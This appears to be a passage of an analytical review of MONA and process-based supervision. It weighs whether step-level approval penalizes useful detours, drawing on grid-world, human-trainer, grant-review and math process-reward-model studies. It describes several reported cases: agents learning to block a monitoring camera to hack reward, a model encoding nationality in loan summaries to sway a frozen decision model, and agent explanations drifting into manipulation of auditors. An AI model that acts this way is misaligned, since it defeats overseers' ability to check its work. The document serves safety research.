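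### What the auditor can't see

The guarantee about experts assumes that the overseer can tell how well the expert would do from the project's current state. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes doubts that an auditor will know enough about the project to do this. He imagines that an AI designing an airplane proposes to email the bolt supplier to ask at what temperature the factory tempers its steel. It may be an excellent question, but an auditor who looks only at this step can't know that without understanding a good deal of aerospace engineering and metallurgy, as well as the design so far, which the agent has been working on all along.

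Myopic training rewards the agent for how its next proposal looks in an audit, not for whether the airplane gets built. Byrnes compares the agent to an employee who believes, each time they write an email, that the world will end just before they press Send and that their boss will then judge the email at the gates of heaven. The audit therefore has to pick out the useful question from a thousand or a million similar-looking ones, not just recognize it as sensible. Byrnes expects the project to go much worse than if the boss did the work herself, unless each audit repeats a substantial part of the project.

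Farquhar and colleagues answer that people can evaluate a plan more easily than they can make one and carry it out. Their overseer has to predict how useful the email will be if the agent continues from there, but doesn't have to know how to design the airplane. The agent can also explain the proposal before the overseer scores it. Filan (2025), who interviewed David Lindner of the MONA team for a podcast, describes the approval as "a human's sense of whether those actions are generally good". Forming that sense is much easier for an auditor than finding one email in a million.

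How much the agent's explanations help depends on what the auditor can check. If the agent explains that a certain tempering temperature would make the bolts brittle, an engineer can look that up. If it offers ten questions that all sound reasonable, an auditor with only a general sense of what is good may not know which one matters. Byrnes expects training to make the explanations more elaborate over time and, where auditors can't check them, to turn them into manipulation or even disinformation. Farquhar and colleagues accept that letting the agent explain itself makes single-step reward hacking more likely.

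An audit that repeats much of the project may still be practical, since developers need to audit only a small fraction of steps. If one audit takes 20 days of engineering work and developers audit one in every 200 of the agent's working days, the audits take one day of engineering work for every ten days the agent works. Farquhar and colleagues allow for approval that takes an entire research project to produce, because an overseer can work on it offline after the agent makes its proposal. The number of audits the agent needs before it learns anything is probably the harder constraint.

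Byrnes thinks auditors will have particular trouble judging steps meant to gather information. When the lidar agent proposes to buy the laser-safety standard for $225, the purchase is worthwhile only if the agent doesn't already know the rule. The auditor can't see what the agent knows. They can ask whether they would be uncertain in its place, but they may know more or less than the agent does. The agent may have learned the rule earlier in the project, while the auditor may have thought longer about the question and has a lifetime of other experience. Approval then trains the agent to gather the information an auditor would expect it to need, which may not be what it needs. This matters for exploration because a detour such as the day with the CD-player manuals begins as a search for information.

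An overseer can get around part of this by scoring the purchase on its expected value. Suppose they think there is a 5% chance that the agent doesn't know the rule, and that a mistake would cost $10,000 to fix. The expected saving is $500, which is more than the price of the documents, so they should approve the purchase whether or not the agent knows the rule. The agent will then sometimes buy documents it doesn't need. This approach fails when the overseer is confident and wrong. If they put the chance at 1%, the expected saving is only $100, which is less than the price, and they turn the request down even if this agent doesn't know the rule. Byrnes notes that tools for reading an agent's uncertainty from its internal workings would solve the problem, but he assumes that overseers don't have them.

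### Reasons no human understands

Sometimes an auditor has all the facts and still can't see why a step is good. In the second game of its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played Move 37, which top players at first took for a blunder. They understood only after the game that it was brilliant. Byrnes cites expert players who said their own teachers would have slapped their wrists for moves like AlphaGo's. He argues that process-based supervision rules out such good actions because it never rewards an AI for understanding something about the world that its supervisor doesn't.

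Farquhar and colleagues largely agree. They write that Move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA. But they point out that the move was good because the rules of Go specify exactly what counts as winning. When the reward only approximates what people want, a baffling strategy with a high score may be a discovery, or it may have led into unfamiliar situations where the reward no longer measures the right thing. People can't reliably tell which has happened, or notice that either has.

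MONA's agents can outperform a human expert, but for Move 37 the overseer would have had to give a high value to the position after the move. The guarantee about expert approval counts how well an expert would actually do after taking over from that position, which might have been better than the expert expected. The overseer would have found that out only by having someone play the game to the end. They could also have used a strong Go program, which might have rated the move highly at once. But if the program had learned to judge positions from finished games, the foresight would still have come from outcomes. That does no harm in Go, but in a task with a flawed reward, the program's judgements would contain the same flaws.

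Byrnes concludes from these three problems that the alignment tax on very capable systems is "potentially infinite", meaning that an AI trained this way might be unable to do anything significant. He assumes actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning, in which one part of the system chooses actions, another estimates how well things will go, and the system plans with a learned model of the world. He puts human learning over a lifetime in the same broad category. He warns that his conclusion might not apply to AI built in other ways, such as on large language models, and worries that there are good counterarguments he didn't try hard enough to find.

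The assumption matters a lot in the bolt supplier example. A system that has to learn engineering from approval alone depends on the overseer to pick the right email out of a million. A language model has already read a great deal about how people run projects, and many of the questions it would ask are sensible before any overseer scores them, so approval may only have to correct it occasionally. This should reduce the capability lost on detours that people take and write about, but it helps much less with a move that no human player would have considered.

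### Why not wait for the outcome?

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the alignment researcher Richard Ngo questioned the value of myopic optimization in 2020. One reason for doubt is how much work it gives the overseer. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, nobody has to decide what the email to the bolt supplier is worth, because the reward for a better airplane would reinforce it later. In MONA, the overseer has to judge the email before there is a reply. In Go, ordinary reinforcement learning can use a program that checks who won, but MONA would need a person to say how much each move is worth, which nobody could have done at AlphaGo's level.

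It is also not obvious that a short horizon makes an agent safer, because every approval function has an equivalent reward function. Let $M(s,a)$ be the overseer's total score for an action, with $M$ equal to zero once the task is over, and define the reward

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a').$$

Suppose an ordinary agent is trained to maximize $R$ over the whole task. The value of an action is then $R$ plus $\gamma$ times the value of the best next action. If the value of that next action is given by $M$, the second term of $R$ cancels it, leaving $M(s,a)$. So a full-horizon learner would assign each action the value $M$ and choose the same actions as the one-step learner. In the lidar example with ideal approval and no discounting, $R$ is the same as the original reward, which is zero until the last step and then equals the quality of the finished unit.

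So short-sighted training doesn't by itself make an agent short-sighted. If an overseer scores each step by its expected effect on next year's profits, the agent that scores best will be one that has learned to predict next year's profits. Farquhar and colleagues mention the risk that an agent learns to optimize internally in their brief discussion of Ngo. This possibility is good for capability, because it means an agent trained on approval can still learn to plan far ahead.

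The safety argument depends on where the numbers come from, which the equivalence leaves out. When designers reward an outcome, training searches for any action that produces it, including actions the designers would have rejected if asked. An overseer who scores each action has a chance to reject them. Designers could convert those scores into the reward $R$, but they would gain nothing, because the overseer would already have forecast the consequences and the agent would have to work out again which actions deserve credit.

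A more difficult objection is that an overseer who forecasts well enough may become vulnerable again. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time. To score the opening, the overseer has to imagine the rest of the book. If the rest would be propaganda that wins them over, a vivid enough forecast of it could do the same, and they would approve the opening for that reason. A vaguer forecast would protect them, but it might not have enough detail to show which bolts a rocket will need months from now. Whether an overseer can forecast engineering well enough without being won over by the propaganda they foresee depends on which requires more detail. MONA's experiments don't help answer this, because their tasks either last two steps or take place on a small grid.

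### Six sources of approval

An overseer could compromise by letting the agent's plan run for a while, in a simulator or in reality, before scoring its first step. Farquhar and colleagues include such compromises in a list of six ways to construct approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. They generally expect the agent to collect more reward but be less safe the more its approval depends on what it actually achieves.

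| Source of approval | Detours it can reward | Multi-step reward hacks |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer's own plan for finishing the task | Those that would help the overseer finish it | Rewarded only if the step would also help the overseer |
| The overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be, with the agent continuing | Those whose point the overseer can see, even if they couldn't carry them out | Rewarded only if the step looks useful to the overseer |
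| A stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market or a research team | Those the forecaster understands | The forecaster may foresee the high reward without mentioning the hack |
| The result when the overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality | Those that turn out to help, even unexpectedly | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing one |
| The result when the agent finishes the task in a simulator | Any that pay off in the simulator | Any that work in the simulator |
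| The result when the agent finishes the task in reality | Any that pay off | The same as in ordinary reinforcement learning |

An overseer who scores by their own plan will give reading the CD-player manuals a low score unless they know what they would do with the notes. Farquhar and colleagues think this is probably too conservative, and expect that it will often be right to score by the overseer's forecast of the agent's progress instead. An overseer could then approve reading the manuals because a cheap lens mount sounds worth looking for, even if they could never design one themselves.

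A stronger forecaster might see promise in the manuals where the overseer sees none, but the overseer then has to trust the forecaster. Another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues illustrates the risk. A language model summarizes a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the application from the summary alone. They built the data so that decisions based on nationality earn more reward. Traders in a prediction market might notice that a summary hints at nationality, correctly predict a high reward and raise the price. The overseer would approve the summary without knowing why the price rose.

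If approval depends on how the task turned out, it can reward a detour whose purpose nobody saw, but it can also reward a hack that nobody noticed. Farquhar and colleagues found that such hacking appears quickly. When approval came from a language model that only checked the agent's summary for mentions of nationality, the agent's loan decisions didn't depend on nationality. They then had a frozen model, one that no longer learned, make the decision from the summary, and used the result as approval. Although training was still myopic, the agent learned to write more or less favourable summaries depending on the applicant's nationality, and the frozen model's decisions changed accordingly.

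An unexpected detour can earn approval only if the overseer lets unexpected results affect the score. Using a simulator limits the damage this can do, because the agent can't learn to exploit real-world features that the simulator leaves out, but it also won't learn detours that depend on those features. Farquhar and colleagues left it to later work to measure which point on the spectrum best balances safety and creativity.

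### Camera Dropbox

Farquhar and colleagues studied how good the approval has to be in Camera Dropbox, a small grid world based on an earlier toy problem by Stuart Armstrong. An agent moves around a four-by-four board with two boxes. The board has a hole in the bottom left corner, and a camera at the other end of the bottom row points toward it. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points for every other move. The episode ends after 50 moves or when the camera sees a box go in.

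The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole. It can get almost twice as much reward by first pushing a box in front of the camera and then pushing both boxes into the hole. The first part of this hack looks like a detour.

To simulate an overseer, Farquhar and colleagues computed the best policy for a corrected reward, which gives 1 point for the first box and takes 1 away for the second. They used this policy's value in each state as the approval. To make the overseer less reliable, they added random noise to the values. They then varied the optimization horizon from one step to the full length of the task.

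When Farquhar and colleagues gave the agent noiseless approval and a one-step horizon, it pushed in one box and left the camera alone. With a longer horizon, it learned to block the camera. As they added noise to the approval, the one-step agent behaved as intended less consistently, and good performance required a longer horizon. Even when the noise was large, they could find a horizon long enough for the agent to do the task but too short for it to learn to block the camera.

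This gap exists because the hack takes more moves than the task. In a version with four semi-transparent boxes, the number needed to block the camera varied from one to three. The more boxes the agent needed, the longer the horizon could be without leading to hacks. If that holds elsewhere, developers could let an agent learn short detours from their actual results and rely on approval only for longer ones. Developers wouldn't know how many moves the shortest hack takes, though, and Farquhar and colleagues advise a conservative estimate.

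They also tried removing the approval altogether. Without it, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it avoided hacking better than an agent with very noisy approval. In the noisiest comparison, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.9. A box in the hole is worth 1, while an ordinary wasted move loses the agent only 0.01 or 0.02, so noise of that size hides almost all the information in the approval about the agent's next move.

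Farquhar and colleagues repeated the experiment with neural networks trained by PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the data released with MONA. With ordinary training, the agent hacked the reward 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA and ideal approval, it never hacked and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training didn't end in hacking in one of the three trials that Farquhar and colleagues ran for their own comparison. They also started MONA from a policy that always hacked, and it unlearned the hack in about as many steps as it needed to learn the intended behaviour from scratch. So MONA both keeps the agent from discovering the hack and stops rewarding it for a hack it already knows.

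These results confirm that one-step training works when the overseer has almost perfect foresight. They provide less evidence about unexpected detours, because the approval came from a policy that already solved the task, so the simulated overseer knew every good strategy on the board. The noise was also as likely to make a state look too good as too bad, whereas an overseer who scores apparent progress consistently undervalues half-finished detours. An agent that copes with a lot of random noise might still never overcome an error that is always in the same direction.

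### An overseer that has to learn

Nobody can compute ideal approval outside a grid world. Heath therefore replaced it in Camera Dropbox with approval from two simple classifiers trained on sampled episodes. One classifier uses the time, the state of the board and an action to estimate the probability that the agent will end up behaving as intended. The other uses the same inputs to estimate the probability that it will end up hacking. The approval is the first probability minus the second. Classifiers like these may recognize a detour that resembles one in their data, but they have little basis for scoring an unfamiliar one.

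In the best run, the classifiers learned from 512 examples and the agent had a one-step horizon. The agent never hacked the reward, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes.

That is far below the 99.9% that the agent reached with ideal approval, but Heath's agent had much less training. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, and no run with learned approval went beyond 3,072, while the original experiments used about a million. Heath also ran most configurations only once, and results can vary between runs with the same settings.

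Heath thinks the agent was probably undertrained. This makes the absence of hacking hard to interpret, because an agent that rarely gets one box into the hole is unlikely to block the camera and get two in. The classifiers may have been too weak to teach it any coherent behaviour. Heath thinks that with a million steps, the agent might learn either to do the task or to hack. It would also help to train an agent with ideal approval for only 1,536 steps. If that agent also failed most of the time, the short training would explain much of the gap, and the learned overseer might be better than 11.9% suggests.

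## Whether human and model overseers mark detours down

The argument about detours holds only if real overseers score steps by apparent progress and so consistently underrate those that later prove useful.

A direct test would take detours that led to a better result and compare the scores overseers gave them before the result was known with the scores for equally valuable steps that looked like progress. Most studies measure how overseers react to steps that look roundabout or unfamiliar, wherever they lead, because this is easier. An overseer who dislikes unfamiliar steps will mark down some good detours, but also many steps that deserve low scores.

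### People who train agents by hand

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) ask which kind of learner people have in mind when they give rewards. In their example, a dog gets a biscuit for each step he takes up the garden path toward the house, and nothing for steps in the other direction. If he takes a biscuit as a sign that the step was right, he will soon walk straight indoors. If he wants as many biscuits as possible, he will keep going up and down the path, much as the simulated bicycle rider kept riding in circles.

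Thirty-nine people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, scored single steps by virtual dogs on a board of nine tiles. The dogs had to learn to follow a path to the house and stay out of the garden. Scores ran from −1, an electric shock, to +1, a few treats. Of the 39 people, 36 gave scores that let a dog gain points overall on at least one circular walk, by their own account of which punishments a dog would accept for which rewards. The longest circle went up the path and back to the start through the garden. A dog gained an average of 1.20 points per lap, despite entering the garden.

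People didn't fully correct this when they trained one dog over time. In a later experiment, 41 people watched a dog walk the path perfectly for seven days in a row. They gradually lowered their rewards for steps along the way but never stopped giving them. By then the long circle earned an average of 0.19 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, traced the same problem to trainers giving more positive reward than negative. In the records they examined, 45 of the 46 people who had trained agents either to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill had done so. If a circular route earns an average of 0.5 points per step, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 values it at about 50 points, so a trainer would have to offer roughly that much at the goal to make the agent stop circling.

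Knox and Stone then modeled each of the 19 car trainers' rewards and trained new agents on these models with different discount factors. When future rewards counted in full, all 19 models led to the worst possible result, in which the car never reached the top. With a discount factor of 0.99, 18 models led to that result. Knox and Stone watched five of the agents that counted future rewards in full, and all five went round in circles. The original trainers had taught an agent that considered only immediate reward, so they might have scored differently if they had seen it start to circle. In a follow-up, *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, Knox and Stone (2013) found that people's generosity with rewards also caused problems in tasks with no end point.

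In these results, people's scores make more sense as feedback on single steps than as amounts to add up, which gives designers a reason besides safety to prefer short horizons. Generous scoring does little to encourage detours under a short horizon, though, because a one-step learner that gets +0.2 for a detour and +0.5 for a direct step still learns to take the direct step.

So it matters how people score a step that leads away from the goal. The car task requires such steps, because the car has to rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb one of them. Knox and Stone found that performance fell as the discount factor rose, so the agents did best when they optimized almost entirely for immediate reward. An agent like that learns to back away from the hill only if its trainer rewards backing away. At least some of the trainers must therefore have approved a detour,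 probably easily, since the trick is well known and anyone watching can see the car pick up speed.

The dog trainers were less uniform than assumed in the argument. Ho and colleagues sorted them by their patterns of scores and found two large groups. Fifteen people rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, which is close to a progress score. Another sixteen rewarded any step onto a path tile, even in the wrong direction, and punished steps into the garden. This second group was scoring whether the dog kept to the rules, so they would not have punished it for turning back along the path. When asked what the dog was supposed to learn, eleven of the sixteen mentioned the house, so most of them had understood the task. But turning back never helped the dog on this board, so we can't tell how either group would have scored a useful retreat.

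A person may also score the same step differently depending on what the agent usually does. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to train a dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones. For two rounds the dog either walked straight through the green, took a legal but roundabout route, or took the shortest legal route. In the third round, every dog took the roundabout route. The workers scored its first step on a scale from −50 to 50:

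| Dog's earlier behaviour | Average score for the same first step |
|---|---|
| Crossed the green tiles | +9.8 |
| Took the roundabout route | −18.3 |
| Took the shortest legal route | −10.8 |

The people who had seen only legal routes punished the start of a roundabout route that would reach the goal without breaking any rule. This suggests that people score a step by whether it improves on what they have come to expect. It isn't evidence that they punish useful detours, because a shorter route was available.

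MacGlashan and colleagues model this kind of score with the *advantage function*,

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s),$$

where $V^\pi(s)$ is, as before, the value of state $s$ under the agent's current policy, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the value if it takes action $a$ first and then follows that policy. For a lidar agent that gives up on the unfamiliar mount, as the engineer did, the advantage of trying it is 4 − 7 = −3. Once the agent has learned to finish the job, the advantage of the same step becomes 10 − 7 = +3. A trainer who scores accurately in this way will punish the agent for starting the detour until it knows how to complete it. MacGlashan and colleagues show that an agent trained on such scores settles on a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. The direct route is one for as long as the agent tends to give up on the mount.

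### Reasoning that goes wrong and recovers

Language models that reason at length often make a mistake, notice it and start again. A process reward model scores each step of this work, and what it has learned about recoveries depends on how its developers labelled the training examples. Suppose a model works out 17 × 24:

| Step | First-error labels | Labels that recognize recovery |
|---|---|---|
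| 17 × 20 = 340 | Right | Right |
| 17 × 4 = 78 | Wrong | Wrong |
| 340 + 78 = 418 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Checking again, 17 × 4 is 68 | Wrong | Right |
| 340 + 68 = 408 | Wrong | Right |

The usual way to label steps for a process reward model is to find the first error and assume that every later step is wrong too. That was reasonable for older models, which rarely went back over their work. When a model does correct itself, though, this method marks as wrong both the step that catches the mistake and the step that gives the correct answer. Some developers instead cut a faulty solution off after the first error, so that solution gives the process reward model no example of recovery.

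Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, proposed the labels in the right-hand column. Under their rules, a step that builds on an error is wrong, while a step that corrects the error or takes a sound new approach is right. They also tested how three publicly available process reward models treat recoveries. They put together two sets of solutions, all of which ended in the correct answer. The solutions in one set contained no errors, and those in the other contained errors that the model had gone on to correct. This is how often each scorer judged the solutions to be correct:

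| Process reward model | No errors | Errors later corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

This comes closer to a direct test than anything in the dog experiments, because the work that the scorers marked down had succeeded. MathShepherd rejected almost three quarters of it. The result is weaker as evidence about detours, partly because errors are more common on hard problems, where a scorer may be less reliable anyway, so difficulty could explain part of the gap. The errors also probably didn't help the solutions succeed. Getting 17 × 4 wrong doesn't help a solver find 408, whereas the lidar agent can't reach its best design without first making the unit worse. The scorers penalized recovery, which an agent needs in order to try things that may fail, but it doesn't follow that they would penalize a necessary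 setback.

The large differences between the scorers also show that scoring steps doesn't have to penalize detours. Yang and colleagues checked the scorers' judgments of individual steps on a separate set of 800 solutions. MathShepherd accepted only 38% of the correct steps, and Skywork only 35%. Qwen's scorer accepted 97% of them, but more than a third of the steps it accepted were wrong. An agent trained with Qwen's scorer could recover from a mistake without losing much reward, but it would also go unpenalized for many mistakes it never corrected.

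First-error labelling seems to explain only a small part of the difference in how useful these scorers are. Yang and colleagues trained two scorers on the same solutions, one with all the steps and one with each solution cut off at its first error, and had each scorer pick the best of 64 answers to every problem. On 500 competition-style problems, the scorer trained on all the steps picked a correct answer 79.2% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the other. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a harder competition, they differed by one problem. Yang and colleagues think another factor is that older training sets contain much shorter solutions than today's scorers have to judge. But a scorer may not need to score each recovery fairly to pick among finished answers, so the small difference doesn't mean that the labels would have little effect on a model trained step by step.

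Whatever the cause, the problem grows as tasks get harder. Yang and colleagues counted words such as "rethink" and "reconsider" in models' solutions and found an average of 2.5 per solution for grade-school problems and 12 for AIME 2024 problems.

### Labels from what happened next

Developers can also label a step by having a model finish the solution from that point several times. If any attempt reaches the correct answer, the step counts as right. This *Monte Carlo* labelling penalizes detours much less, since a strange step passes if it can still lead to the correct answer. It would probably also pass an error like 17 × 4 = 78, because a model that checks its work could still reach 408.

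How lenient this method is depends on the model that finishes the solutions. If a step is sound but the model can't make use of it, the step counts as wrong. Yang and colleagues had two models of similar size label the steps of 1,000 solutions this way, with eight attempts per step in their main experiments. The two models agreed on only 79% of the steps, and they agreed less often on longer solutions.

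People who build process reward models generally regard the leniency as a fault and try to remove it. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) includes instructions for a language model that grades steps after seeing how the reasoning continued. The grader must mark a step incorrect if later reasoning corrected a flaw in it, even when the final answer was right. Flaws include errors, inconsistencies and a "misleading direction". This rule is sensible for a slip in arithmetic. But suppose a model tries an approach that fails, learns from the failure why the problem is hard, and then solves it. A grader that follows the instructions could well mark the failed approach incorrect, even after seeing that it helped. The instructions show what the developers wanted from the grader, but not how often it would mark down a useful failure.

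A score may not distinguish a false step from one that is only indirect. According to *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025), existing process reward models use one number both to detect errors and to guide the model toward the best path. A detour without mistakes can rate well on the first and badly on the second, but the model in training receives only the combined score.

Standard tests are also unlikely to expose the problem. ProcessBench, which *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still uses, tests whether a scorer can find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there isn't one, so a scorer can get full marks without judging a recovery from an error. Some developers have begun to score the whole line of reasoning as well as its steps, as in *ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025), which would at least let credit for a good ending offset a low score for an earlier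 step.

### Raters who prefer typical answers

In mathematics, a scorer can in principle check whether a step is true. People comparing essays or jokes have to rely more on taste, which seems to favour the familiar. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found that people who rate answers for training tend to prefer those to which a *base model* assigns a higher probability, even when the competing answers are equally correct. A base model is a language model trained only to predict text.

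A reward model that learned these preferences perfectly would also learn their bias, and collecting more ratings wouldn't remove it. If raters in effect add half a point for every factor of ten in an answer's probability, an answer a thousand times less likely than another has to be 1.5 points better in other respects to get the same rating. A finished joke can make up the difference by being funny, but a proposed step that would pay off later is less able to, because the rater can't see its benefits yet.

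The finding concerns equally correct answers, so it measures a preference for the familiar and doesn't show that raters reject better answers. It also doesn't show that a model trained on their ratings has lost the ability to give unusual answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a remedy proposed by Zhang and colleagues, called Verbalized Sampling. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, for example, instead of one, with a probability for each, and then picks one at random according to those probabilities. The method needs no further training, so any variety it restores must already have been available to the model. Raters aren't always the cause of uniform output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that training on example answers, without ratings, can leave a model's output either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model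 and the data.

### Experts who judge research proposals

Much like an overseer in MONA, scientists who review grant proposals read about work that nobody has carried out yet and estimate what will come of it. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, turned a real grant competition at an American medical school into an experiment. They recruited 142 researchers to evaluate 150 short proposals on endocrine-related disease and randomly assigned 15 to each, which produced 2,130 scores from 1 to 10. Reviewers and applicants did not know each other's identities.

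To measure novelty, a librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical keywords, and Boudreau and colleagues counted how many pairs of those keywords had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of some 21 million articles. Among proposals alike in topic, length, the author's publication record and several other respects, the most novel would score about 2.7 points lower than the least novel. That is a large penalty, since the scores had a standard deviation of 2.6.

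The penalty falls mainly on the most novel fifth of the proposals. Among the least novel proposals, evaluators gave higher scores to those that were somewhat more novel, so they didn't simply prefer the familiar. An agent trained on such judgements might learn to propose small departures from standard practice and to avoid large ones.

The size of the penalty depends heavily on the statistical adjustments, and Boudreau and colleagues had the details needed to make them for only 689 of the scores. Without the adjustments, the difference shrank to about a quarter of a point, too small to distinguish from zero. Novel proposals did about as well as the others, apparently because they had other features that evaluators liked. For an AI agent deciding whether to make an otherwise fixed plan more unusual, the larger, adjusted figure is the relevant one, while the unadjusted figure is closer to showing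 how many unusual plans overseers approve.

We can't tell from either figure whether the evaluators were wrong. As with the raters of text, the study measured how evaluators responded to unfamiliar ideas. Boudreau and colleagues couldn't observe how good the proposals were, and they acknowledge that highly novel research may have worse prospects on average. They favour the explanation that evaluators misjudge ideas from outside the established way of thinking, but the scores would look much the same if the evaluators had been right to be wary.

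Evaluators with more expertise gave lower scores. Those who had published on endocrine-related disease scored proposals 0.37 points lower than those who hadn't, and evaluators whose work was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than those whose work was furthest from it. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that experts notice more of a proposal's faults. They found no sign that closeness to the subject changed the penalty for novelty. If this carries over to AI, a developer who replaces a generalist overseer with a specialist should expect lower scores overall and the same penalty for very unusual steps.

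Supporters of MONA hope that an agent could win approval for an odd-looking step by explaining it. The proposals in this competition were themselves explanations, averaging almost 1,400 words, and the most novel ones still lost points. A better explanation may help. About a fifth of the proposals began with an overview or introduction, and these scored nearly two points higher than otherwise similar proposals without one. If the introduction raised the score, it would make up for most of the novelty penalty. But careful authors may simply be more likely to include one. The same analysis also associates each added figure with a loss of more than a point, which the figures themselves are unlikely to have caused.

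## Scoring steps compared with scoring results in language models

Overseers may give unfamiliar steps low scores without making the systems trained on those scores less capable. Most of the evidence on this comes from language models, because developers have tried both step scores and outcome scores on them, usually with mathematics problems whose final answers are easy to check.

Developers use step scores for two purposes, and a scorer that is good for one may be bad for the other. In *selection*, a model writes many complete solutions and the scorer picks the best. If one solution in 50 takes an unusual route that works, a scorer that scores the route low will discard that solution, but the model is just as likely to try the route next time because selection doesn't change the model. In *training*, the scores change the model. Low scores make the unusual route rarer, and the model may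 eventually stop trying it. Training also teaches the model to exploit the scorer's mistakes, since any flawed step that gets a high score becomes more common.

### Grade-school mathematics

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of supervision. They used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with 7,118 for training and 1,319 for testing.

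The researchers trained two scorers. For the outcome scorer, they gave every step in a solution the same label, based on whether the final answer was right. For the process scorer, people read 1,560 solutions and marked the first step with a major mistake.

Uesato and colleagues tested selection by having the model write 96 solutions to each test problem and choosing the final answer with the highest total score. For training, they repeatedly used a scorer to find good solutions and then trained the model to imitate them. With the outcome scorer, they kept the best of 96 complete solutions. With the process scorer, they generated 96 candidates for the next step, kept the best one and continued from there. The process version gave a step no credit for what came after it, so it had a one-step horizon, as in MONA.

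All four models in this comparison had first learned to imitate human-written solutions:

| Use of the scorer | Scorer | Wrong final answers | Right answers with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection only | Outcome | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Selection only | Process | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Training and selection | Outcome | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Training and selection | Process | 12.9% | 3.8% |

After training, the two methods differed by about three test problems out of 1,319, which could easily be chance. So one-step training on judgements of correctness did not measurably reduce competitiveness here. Grade-school problems rarely require an indirect approach, though, and the step-by-step search stopped after 15 steps.

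The two scorers were also more alike than their names suggest. Uesato and colleagues had few human labels, so they started the process scorer from the outcome scorer's weights. The outcome scorer's predictions also agreed more closely with people's judgements of the steps than with the outcome labels it had learned from. It had apparently learned to recognize bad steps because bad steps tend to lead to wrong answers.

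Learning from final answers alone harmed reasoning more than accuracy. One model was given only five worked examples in its prompt, then trained on whichever of its own solutions reached the right answer. With a majority vote among its solutions, it got 23.5% of the answers wrong, about the same as the 22.3% for a model trained to imitate human-written solutions. But 19.8% of its right answers were reached through flawed reasoning, compared with 11.4% for the model trained on human-written solutions.

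An early experiment by Uesato and colleagues is more relevant to the worry about detours. They used a scorer to choose each step as the model worked, instead of waiting for complete solutions. This raised the final-answer error by one to two percentage points, possibly because some good solutions look second best halfway through.

### OpenAI's negative alignment tax

Hunter Lightman and colleagues made a larger comparison in 2023 with MATH, a set of harder problems. According to OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), they generated many solutions to each test problem, had a process scorer and an outcome scorer each select the solution it rated highest, and counted how often that solution had the right answer. The process scorer did better regardless of the number of solutions, and its lead grew as that number increased. *AI capabilities can be significantly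 improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the improvement at about 8%.

A process scorer has an advantage when a model gets the right answer by luck. If two errors cancel out, an outcome scorer learns to approve both, while a person checking each step marks them as wrong. This probably also explains why the process scorer's lead grows with the pool of solutions, since a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong one that the outcome scorer rates highly.

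OpenAI concluded that process supervision had a "negative alignment tax", at least in mathematics, meaning that the safer method was also the more capable one. The comparison behind this claim showed that a scorer trained on people's judgements of steps was better at selecting correct solutions than one trained on final results. It did not show that a model trained on such judgements would find better solutions, because the solutions, including any detours in them, were generated before they were scored. OpenAI also said that it was unknown how far the result would extend beyond mathematics.

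The result may not extend even to harder mathematics. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding by Zheng and colleagues that existing process reward models typically fail to generalize to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. On such problems, an ordinary language model asked to criticize each step did better than the reward models.

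### Correct steps and promising steps

The annotators in both projects judged whether each step was correct, not whether it brought the solution closer. Uesato and colleagues told theirs to mark a step if it contained false information or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the right answer. Suppose a model begins 17 × 24 by listing the prime factors of 24 and then never uses them. This step would score low on progress, but it is correct, so these annotators would not have marked it. They would have marked an attempt that the solver had to abandon, but not a slow or roundabout route.

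The lidar agent's day with the CD-player manuals also contains no errors. We therefore can't use most of the results in mathematics to estimate how much capability a system loses if its overseer grades apparent progress. They mostly show what happens when an overseer objects to errors, which restricts detours much less.

This is partly because correctness is easy to check in mathematics. *PRO-Step* (2026) notes that research on process reward models still focuses mostly on formal reasoning, where logic determines whether a step is right. In *LeanPRM* (2026), the labels come from Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Lean can verify that a step is valid, but a valid step may not help complete the proof.

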